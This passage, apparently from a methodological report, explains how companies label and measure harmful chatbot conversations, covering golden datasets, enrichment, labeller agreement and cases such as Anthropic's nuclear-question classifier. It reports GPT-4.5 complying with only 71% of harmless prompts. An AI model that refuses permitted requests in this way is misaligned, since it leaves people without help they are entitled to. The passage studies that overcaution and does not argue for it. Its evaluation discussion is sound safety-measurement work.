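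OpenAI's other estimates give a rough idea of how much counting users instead of messages might change the result, because each pair uses the same description for both. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, a ratio of five to one. The ratio was seven to one for psychosis or mania, but only three to one for suicide. The wider definition used for suicide-related messages could explain the smaller ratio, but so could people returning to the subject many times in a week. The published figures aren't detailed enough to tell which. The three user percentages also can't be added together, because some users show signs of more than one kind of risk.

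### Risk that appears over time

Sometimes no single message meets the definition. A user might write angrily about a former partner in one conversation and, a week later, ask how to find out where someone lives. The request could be innocent on its own, and a labeller who saw only the second conversation would probably mark it as harmless.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to handle such cases, both within a conversation and across several. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So far, the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

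OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, counting how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spanning several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

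The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. A rise in safe replies from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves 70% of replies unsafe and the second leaves 10%. The tests also cannot measure how often risk builds up in real traffic, since OpenAI designed the conversations to contain it.

Labelling long conversations also requires deciding how to score the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply, but these tests grade every reply and report the share that comply with policy. Grading every reply catches a dangerous one in the middle of a conversation, but one dangerous reply among 20 still leaves a score of 95%. A company that considers one dangerous reply too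 many should also report the share of conversations that contain at least one.

Rules for human labelling have to specify how much of the conversation history the labeller sees. Phang and colleagues gave their classifier the earlier messages but instructed it to judge only the last one. A company could label a sample twice, first without the history and then with it, to see how many cases depend on context. To label risk that spans conversations, the company needs a unit such as "one user over 30 days", which means reading much more private material. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not detect harm that built up across conversations.

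### Why the rules change, and what each label must record

Labellers can't settle all the rules before they start reading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they read, which the paper calls "criteria drift". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some people added a criterion when they met a new kind of error, and several went back to change earlier grades.

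Some of these revisions correct a real omission. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant scoring the severity of blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that the same loss is more serious for a child. Other revisions lower the standard. Two people in Shankar and colleagues' study first required every extracted name to be a proper noun but, after seeing how the model behaved, wanted to accept outputs where most were. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happen to see. The second kind is dangerous in chatbot monitoring, because if labellers get used to a common poor reply and stop objecting to it, the model will appear to have improved.

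Labellers should therefore be able to propose changes to the rules but not make them alone while they work. The company can have them label a pilot batch, discuss the difficult cases and revise the rules before it freezes them for the main batch. McBain and colleagues similarly developed their criteria on pilot conversations and finalised them before checking the classifier. Once the rules are frozen, the person responsible for the policy decides on each proposed change and records the reason.

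Every label should also record which version of the policy the labeller applied. Suppose version 1 of the self-harm rule counts an attempt as present risk only if it happened in the past month, and version 2 extends this to 12 months. If the daily count of present-risk cases rises from 1,000 to 1,200 on the day of the change, nobody can interpret the rise without knowing which labels follow which version. Any change that could alter a label needs a new version number, even if the company regards it as a clarification.

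Category names don't reliably show what a test covers. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the underlying test, but merged "harassment" into "hate" and kept the name "hate". Someone who compared scores by name alone would miss that "violence" and "gore" are the same test, and might assume that "hate" still covers only what it did before.

A version number shows which rulebook applied, but not which rule decided the case. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most annotation projects lose this information, and proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. In the self-harm example, a company that had recorded them could find the cases labelled under the rule on past attempts and relabel only those under version 2. It would also need to record the unit labelled and how much context the labeller saw.

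When a definition changes, relabelling old material can make past and new results comparable again. When OpenAI created its tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, it also ran them on the August version of GPT-5. On the mental health test, the August model scored 0.273 and the October model 0.926. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old model, but to make the same comparison for live traffic, a company needs the old conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones as its taxonomies and methods change.

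## Building the golden dataset

A golden dataset is a set of conversations labelled by experts. A company uses it to check whether its reviewers, LLM judges and safety classifiers apply its labelling rules correctly, by scoring their labels against the experts'. If the experts' labels are wrong, or the conversations are unlike real ones, the scores will be misleading.

### Where the examples come from

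The simplest source of examples is a random sample of live traffic, which works well for anything common. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking test made of 1,918 sentences from representative, de-identified conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. Factual claims are easy to find in such conversations, but harm is much rarer, so most harmful examples have to come from other sources.

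| Source | What it adds | The problem if the company uses nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Ordinary conversations in their real proportions | Hardly any harmful examples |
| Classifier flags | Real harmful conversations, about one flag in seven in the running example | No examples of what the classifier misses |
| User reports | Some of the harm that the classifier missed | Only harm that users notice and choose to report |
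| Red-team findings (from people who attack the system to test it) | New methods of attack | Far more skill and persistence than most users show |
| Synthetic cases | Examples too rare, dangerous or private to collect | Tidier and more alike than real conversations |

Flagged conversations are easy to collect, but a classifier tested only on conversations it flagged would appear to miss nothing. The company can also read conversations that scored just below the threshold. In the running example, about one in 168 conversations between the lower and middle thresholds is harmful, compared with one in 5,000 among all unflagged conversations.

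The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in software that marks possible tumours on medical scans. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lets developers include extra diseased cases in a test, including difficult ones, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. If the company fills its dataset with conversations that its old classifier missed, that classifier will score zero, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

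OpenAI knowingly accepts some of this distortion. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. GPT-5.5 broke policy in 17.8% of the harassment cases. In a separate test on representative traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. The difficult set can show whether a known weakness is improving, but OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic, so publishing 17.8% as the model's failure rate would alarm people needlessly.

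Mixing sources limits the effect of any one source's flaws. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise language models, aims for 100 harmful prompts in each category: 30 written by hand, 40 taken from existing datasets and 30 synthetic. It paraphrases the synthetic prompts to remove traces of the model that generated them. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising that model's style, especially if most of the harmful examples were synthetic and most of the harmless ones were real.

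### Harmless lookalikes

A golden dataset also needs harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI has tested its models with "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, and with a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. For self-harm, the dataset might include a nurse asking how to treat an overdose or a student writing about suicide in *Hamlet*. If all the harmless examples were about recipes and holidays, a classifier that flagged every mention of death could score very well.

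Medical researchers call this mistake spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". This inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The paper cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated diagnostic performance about threefold.

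The company should report results on harmless lookalikes separately from those on harmful cases. On OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output for 99% of harmful prompts but complied with only 71% of the harmless ones. These figures concern the chatbot's own refusals, but a classifier can also catch most harmful cases while wrongly flagging many harmless ones, and a single average would hide this.

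### Expert labels and disputed cases

Two experts should label each conversation without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's score, and a third should settle their disagreements. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes this procedure for posts on the social network Bluesky. The two annotators first labelled a random sample and disagreed on 31 posts. They settled 21 of these through discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. The two then applied the revised guidelines to the remaining groups. They agreed on every post in the "safe" group but disagreed on 120 posts that resembled moderated ones and on 163 that Bluesky had moderated.

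It is better to keep disputed cases in the golden dataset, give them the label the third expert chose, mark them as disputed and report the results with and without them. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real life. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a golden dataset of 500 conversational exchanges that includes only those on which both evaluators agreed perfectly on all three qualities they rated. *BELLS-O* also leaves out borderline content. Suppose a fifth of harmful conversations are borderline, and a classifier catches 40% of those and 90% of the rest. Its recall is 80%, but on a test set without borderline cases it would be 90%.

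The company should also record who the experts were and how it combined their judgements, as the FDA recommends for medical tests. The FDA adds that clinicians who set the reference labels should not take part in the test. A clinician who labelled the golden dataset will naturally agree with it.

Because expert time is expensive, some projects rely on too little of it. *ExpGuard* (2026) covers finance, medicine and law, but had specialists directly check labels only in finance. Agreement there was very high, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts, and the paper cites this as support for the medical and legal labels too. This is weak evidence, because a method that labels financial fraud correctly may still mislabel a question about drug doses.

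Experts make mistakes too, and models can help find them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) re-examines an established benchmark for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models picked out suspicious labels, and independent professionals reviewed them under a majority rule fixed in advance. They changed 211 of the 307 labels. These changes affected about 4% of the benchmark's 4,917 examples, enough to obscure the difference between two good classifiers. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, also uses models as assistants but bases its final labels on the policy text, the evidence and expert review. If a model set the labels instead, the company would partly be measuring how closely its classifiers resembled that model.

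### How many examples

The number of harmful examples determines how precisely the company can estimate recall. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula. For a 95% confidence interval, it comes to:

harmful examples needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

If the company expects recall near 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 harmful examples. This formula is an approximation, and a more conservative table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 158 for the same target. At the running example's recall of 80%, the formula gives 246.

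The formula's second step divides the number of positives needed by their prevalence to find how many random cases to draw. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* needed 73 women with cancer, and about 20% of the women referred to the breast clinic had it, so 365 patients were enough. A chatbot company that needs 139 harmful conversations at a prevalence of 0.1% would have to draw about 139,000 conversations. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person 6,950 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

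Companies therefore use enrichment, which means including a much larger share of harmful cases than live traffic contains. A first version might have 160 harmful conversations, 160 lookalikes and 160 ordinary ones. Two experts could label all 480 in a combined 48 hours, not counting the time to find candidates or settle disputes. But 160 harmful examples are enough for only one overall estimate. If a quarter of them are in Spanish, recall in Spanish is estimated from 40 conversations, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at 90% recall. A company that needs a reliable figure for each language or type of harm has to collect enough examples of each.

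### The price of enrichment

Because of the base-rate effect, a classifier's precision can be far higher on an enriched set than in live traffic. The running example's classifier has 99.4% precision on a set that is half harmful, but only 13.8% in live traffic.

The FDA notes that a corrected figure requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the test. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* describes the same limit in a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that the researchers had to recruit children with and without it separately, so they could not directly estimate how often a positive result is right. If the company knows the live prevalence, it can calculate precision using recall and the false positive rate from the golden dataset.

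However, this correction fails if the harmless examples are mostly lookalikes. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations might flag 10% of lookalikes. With 80% recall and a prevalence of 0.1%, using the 10% rate would give an estimated live precision of 0.8%, far below the true 13.8%. The set's 160 ordinary conversations avoid this bias, but they are too few to measure a rate of 0.5%, since the classifier would probably flag one or none of them. The company can get a better estimate from the live system. The classifier flags 0.58% of all traffic, so if reviewers find that 86% of a random sample of flags are wrong, the false positive rate is about 0.5%.

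Recall depends on the mix of harmful examples, but it doesn't depend on prevalence in this way. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of explicit statements about suicide and 60% of indirect ones. On a golden dataset with equal numbers of each, recall is 77.5%. If 80% of the harmful conversations in live traffic are indirect, live recall is 67%. To reweight the results, the company would need to know the live mix, which it can learn only from harmful conversations found in randomly sampled traffic.

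Enrichment can also change how people label. The FDA warns that readers who realise a test contains many abnormal cases may read differently, which it calls context bias. Reviewers who know that half the conversations are harmful will probably be quicker to see harm in the next one.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic met some of these limits when it built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. The classifier is meant to separate worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators that they could share without revealing classified information, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

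The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could supply a normal test set. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic prompts, which numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

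In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test is too small to support that conclusion, because only about 80 of its 300 prompts were harmless. We can infer this from the overall accuracy of 96.2%. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Here the limit is nearly 4%, and it applies only to harmless prompts like those in the test.

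Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless discussion of current affairs. Anthropic observed that its synthetic cases were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while real conversations were often ambiguous.

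The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but it does not measure recall on real traffic, because someone seeking real help with a weapon may write less openly than a tester. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no precision or recall figures for that traffic.

Synthetic data was a reasonable way to start, given what the two sides could share. Because of the false alarms, the lookalikes in the next version should include conversations about nuclear weapons in the news, rewritten if privacy rules prevent Anthropic from keeping the originals.

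### Finding the gaps: Pinterest's framework

A company would rather find such gaps before launch. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform measures its golden dataset's coverage and chooses what to add. Specialists in Pinterest's policies label the items and settle disputes. Because their time is limited, Pinterest prioritises trustworthy labels and broad coverage over size.

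Pinterest measures the breadth of its golden dataset by its semantic coverage. One model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images near each other, and a second model sorts the embeddings into 256 clusters. Semantic coverage is the share of these clusters with at least one item in the golden dataset. If the dataset has images in 192 clusters, coverage is 75%. A cluster is easy to cover because it needs only one image, whether or not that image is harmful.

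A second measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the dataset's mix of clusters with the mix in live traffic. It first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint, *M*, and then averages their distances from it:

JSD = ½ KL(dataset ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(live ‖ *M*)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, multiplies each cluster's share of the dataset or of live traffic by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the midpoint share, then adds up the products. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cluster in common. With only two clusters, split 90/10 in live traffic and 50/50 in the dataset, the midpoint is 70/30 and the divergence is about 0.15. Pinterest uses the measure to see how far the dataset has moved from live traffic. It does not try to bring the figure down to zero, because it deliberately includes extra rare content and difficult cases.

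To choose new items, Pinterest gathers candidates from sources such as user reports and the random samples it uses to measure prevalence. A model trained on the embeddings estimates each candidate's propensity score, which is how likely it is to belong to the existing golden dataset. Pinterest sends the lowest-scoring items to its specialists first because they are least like what the dataset already contains, and it repeats the process with each new version of the dataset. This saves specialists from labelling many near-copies of the same image. But if harm is very rare, most unusual candidates will be harmless, so a chatbot company would also need to search for harm.

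Tian and colleagues compared labellers on a golden dataset of adult content with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The table shows some of their results, each given as the difference in percentage points from one non-expert reviewer's score. F1 combines precision and recall, and informedness is recall minus the false positive rate.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Informedness |
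|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 | −25.3 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as one non-expert but not yet as good as specialists. The F1 scores support this for most of the models. But F1 doesn't count harmless items that were correctly left unflagged, and on informedness all eight combinations of model and prompt did worse than the single reviewer, by between 3.0 and 34.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught many more positive items than the reviewer, but its false positive rate must have been at least 47.7%. That rate would probably be lower in live traffic, because the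 golden dataset contains many difficult cases. Even so, a company that chose its labeller by F1 on a balanced set could end up with far too many false alarms. The three-person majority was the only labeller in the comparison that beat the single reviewer on both recall and false positives.

Much of the framework would work for conversations, including the specialist labels, the search for unfamiliar items and the comparison of labellers on one dataset. The coverage measure is harder to transfer. A reviewer can usually judge an image by looking at it, while the harm in a conversation may depend on one message among fifty, or on the chatbot's reply. Text embeddings also tend to group conversations by subject. An essay about suicide in *Hamlet* and a student's hints about her own plans could fall into the same cluster, which would count as covered even if the dataset contained only the essay.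 A chatbot company could use clusters to find missing subjects, but it should also count its examples by the categories in its labelling rules, such as level of risk, fiction or fact, language, and length of conversation.

### Keeping part of the set hidden

Repeated testing makes a golden dataset less trustworthy. Suppose engineers test 20 prompts for an LLM judge on 139 harmful examples, and every prompt has a true recall of 90%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would be about 95% by luck. Real prompts produce many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

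The company should therefore split the dataset. Engineers can use one part as often as they like, while a separate team keeps the other part hidden and uses it only for final checks. Neither part, nor near copies of it, should enter the classifier's training data. At Pinterest, engineers change a prompt, test it on the golden dataset and repeat until it reaches a target. This improves prompts quickly, but Tian and colleagues describe no hidden part for checking the final prompt, so the results for their optimised prompts may be somewhat too high.

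The FDA prefers new test cases whenever developers have retrained their software. If they do reuse cases, it recommends that they:

- draw each test at random from a larger pool that grows over time;
- limit how many times they use each case;
- give developers only summary results, and log every use of the data;
- report results on old and new cases separately.

If a classifier does much better on reused test cases than on new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the reused cases.

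### New versions and retired examples

The company should never edit a published version of the golden dataset. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* gives its dataset file a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It keeps each reviewer's choice and the rule that decided the label, and any correction will go into a second version with its own hash. *RuleSafe-VL* also requires a new version for any substantive change to its scoring scripts. Running the current classifier on the old and new versions shows how much of a change in its score comes from the dataset.

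When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the dataset under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content have become forbidden or allowed, before Pinterest changes any reviewer's instructions or model's prompt. Pinterest also occasionally reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the dataset. Since nothing in the test has changed, a different result points to a technical fault. A poor result on only the newest examples suggests that the content on the platform has changed.

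Some examples eventually stop being useful. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's models scored nearly perfectly on its older standard tests, so the tests could no longer detect small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing those results and use harder conversations based on live traffic. The FDA recommends retiring scans from equipment that no longer represents current practice. For a chatbot, outdated examples might include replies in the style of an old model, or attacks that nobody uses any more.

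A company should still keep a small sample of the easy examples and test the classifier on it before each launch. After an update, the classifier may start to miss easy examples it has caught for years, and a set of only the latest difficult cases would not reveal this.

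## Running the human labelling

A golden dataset shows whether labellers are right about a few hundred conversations, but they also label thousands that no expert has read. The company must decide who reads each conversation, how many people label it, and what to do when they disagree.

### Who does the labelling

In the running example, reading the 5,795 daily flags would take 48 people, each reading for six hours a day. Few companies could hire that many clinicians. A workable team has general labellers for most conversations, specialists in one kind of harm for severe or disputed cases, and a few experts who label the golden dataset and answer questions that the rules don't cover.

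Even experts need training in the rules. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 licensed clinicians rated how safely chatbots had responded to simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. When two clinicians rated the same conversation, their ratings differed 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues attribute this partly to limited training and partly to rating options that were hard to tell apart.

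*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which six clinicians received training and a form with 30 specific items. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. On 25% of the ratings, at least one of the three disagreed with the others. Comparing two clinicians at a time, as in the first trial, gives 229 disagreements in 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. This is far below the first trial's 57%, but the rating scale, the conversations and the group of clinicians had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from training.

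New labellers can practise on examples that come with explained answers, then take a test on new examples before their labels count. The test needs plenty of harmful examples and separate pass marks for recall and false positives, since overall accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare.

Once labellers have qualified, the company can keep checking them by mixing conversations with known answers into their ordinary queue. Suppose 5% of a labeller's 120 daily conversations are tests and half of these are harmful. The labeller will see three harmful tests a day, so it will take about four weeks to measure recall of around 80% to within 10 percentage points. These tests should not come from the hidden part of the golden dataset, because labellers who receive feedback will learn the answers.

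### From the queue to a final label

Ordinary labellers can also work in blind pairs, as the experts do for the golden dataset, but the company needs a rule for combining their labels. If each labeller catches 70% of harmful conversations and their errors are independent, at least one will catch 91%, but both will catch only 49%. For a rare, severe harm, one flag should therefore be enough to send the conversation to an adjudicator. If each labeller wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the adjudicator will read about 4% of them.

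When a harm is common and mild, labelling more conversations once is usually better than labelling fewer twice. If 10% of conversations are sycophantic, labelling 1,000 conversations once gives a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for labelling 500 twice. These margins include only sampling error, so a second person should still label a random subset to show how reliable the first labels are.

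| Choice | Rare and severe, such as a suicide plan | Common and mild, such as flattery |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Specialist | General labeller |
| Labels per conversation | Two, both blind | One, with a second for a random 10% |
| Final label | An adjudicator decides if either labeller flags it | The first label stands |
| Test conversations | Many harmful examples | Close to the real mix |
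| Turnaround | Minutes or hours if someone may be in danger | About a week |

Adjudication can start with a discussion. In the first two stages of labelling for *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, two annotators discussed each disagreement, and a senior researcher decided if they could not agree. Another stage used a majority vote of three workers, and the senior researcher settled only the 4.2% of cases in which all three gave different answers. The company should save the original labels before any discussion, because the more senior or confident person may persuade the other.

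The order in which reviewers read flags can distort measurements. If the company in the running example has only 40 reviewers, about 1,000 flags will go unread each day. Reviewers who sensibly start with the highest scores will leave the low-scoring flags unread, and most of those are probably harmless, so the precision calculated from the flags they read will be too high. The random sample used for measurement therefore needs its own queue, which reviewers finish every week. Anyone who finds a person in danger in that sample should pass the case on immediately.

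*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts a model's label automatically only when the model's score is very high or very low. People label everything in between. Reviewers spot-check automatic and human labels at the same rate, and corrections made after appeals go back into the training data.

Adjudicators should also record why the labellers disagreed. If one labeller made a mistake, that person needs feedback, but repeated disagreement over the same rule suggests that the rule is unclear. Bentley and colleagues found 34% disagreement on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human help, and saw this as a reason to clarify the definitions. The person responsible for the policy can review such cases every week or two.

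### Agreement and correctness

Suppose two labellers each flag 20 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only 10 of their flags are on the same ones:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%. This sounds excellent, but they would have agreed on 96% even if they had never flagged the same conversation. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each flagged the same number of conversations at random:

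kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller flags 2% of conversations. By chance alone, both would flag a given conversation with probability 0.02 × 0.02, and neither would with probability 0.98 × 0.98. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0004 + 0.9604, or 96.08%. The labellers' observed agreement is 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

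Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. If the two labellers had each flagged half the conversations and still agreed on 98%, kappa would be 0.96, so a company should not expect the same kappa on live traffic as on a balanced test set. It should publish the full table, or at least how many conversations both labellers flagged and how many only one flagged.

Kappa cannot show whether the labellers are right. If 20 of the 1,000 conversations are harmful and both labellers flag the same 10 of them and nothing else, kappa is 1 but recall is 50%. The company can discover the low recall only by comparing the labellers' labels with the experts'.

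When agreement is low, the company should check whether the disagreements mostly involve one labeller, who may need more training, or one rule, which may need rewriting. When agreement is high but the labels don't match the golden dataset, the labellers have probably all learned the same mistake, or the expert label is wrong. Adding labellers will not help, because they will repeat the mistake. The company has to correct the training, the rule or the golden dataset, then relabel the affected conversations.

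### Why labellers miss rare harms

People can make the same mistake simply because what they are looking for is rare. After reading hundreds of harmless conversations, a labeller comes to expect the next one to be harmless too. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalysed laboratory data on students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous cells (blasts) and others. When the students knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts, they missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. When most labellers are wrong about an image, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

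They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that the platform wanted labelled. A third of the images that participants saw came from a separate set with known answers, and participants received feedback on these. The experiment randomly divided users into four groups, varying two things:

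- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback.
- Participants answered either yes or no, or gave the probability that the image showed a blast.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10–15% of other cells, whichever way they answered. With 50% feedback, they missed fewer blasts but wrongly flagged more of the other cells. The images they labelled were the same, so the difference came from the feedback.

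Probabilities helped once the researchers combined several people's answers. A labeller who would otherwise answer "no" can express doubt by giving a 40% probability. With 20% feedback, majority votes of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averages of nine probabilities missed far fewer.

The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities, using the images with known answers to correct people's tendency to guess too low. If *p* is the original probability and *q* the corrected one, the formula is:

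ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = α × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

α and β take the values that best fit the known answers. If both were 1, for example, an estimate of 30% would become 54%, changing a "no" to a "yes", while an estimate of 5% would rise only to 12.5%.

In the 20% feedback group, recalibrating each person's answers separately raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%. A participant who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen only about 13 blasts with known answers, too few for a reliable correction. Averaging nine of these corrected answers and recalibrating the averages lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Image classifiers trained on the various labels showed much the same pattern. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback group missed 24% of blasts.

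The task used medical images, and Epping and colleagues warn that the effect may differ in content moderation. Participants were also competing for prizes, and blasts were 200 times as common in the experiment as harmful conversations are in the running example. The experiment gives a chatbot company good reason to test its labellers for the same bias, but the company can't use the results to estimate how many harmful conversations its labellers miss.

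Balanced feedback is best suited to finding rare, severe harms when an adjudicator checks every flag. It could inflate estimates of prevalence. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, raising labellers' false positive rate by half a percentage point would add about 500 wrong flags.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of test conversations for monitoring labellers, with the same share of positives as real data. This is difficult when harm is very rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller who saw six test conversations a day would see a harmful one about every 167 working days. The company could instead have experts recheck some conversations that labellers marked as harmless, sampling more heavily from those with high classifier scores.

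### When experts disagree

The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many replies the clinicians rated undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rated half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated a fifth undesirable.

Researchers had already questioned whether expert labels should count as the truth. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023), a Google study, compared more than 100 crowd raters with trust and safety experts on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. The disagreements followed patterns linked to the structure and content of the conversations and to the raters' reasons. The paper proposed using the crowd's disagreement as information instead of trying to remove it.

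*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the history of this view. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the material. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Some researchers now want to preserve the whole range of opinions and test models against it.

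The traditional view is that disagreement is mostly error, which better training and clearer rules can remove. The improvement between the two rounds of the VERA-MH work supports this view. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescents' mental health, offers weaker support. Ten clinicians took part, with three rating each conversation independently. Calibration sessions brought their ratings closer together, but disagreements remained.

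Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue for keeping disagreement between raters. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies for eight qualities on five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they treated anything below 0.40 as poor. Ratings differed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

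Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a score of 2, because few explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores would give a number that neither believed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve the disagreement, since it would require one psychiatrist to give up a reasonable clinical position.

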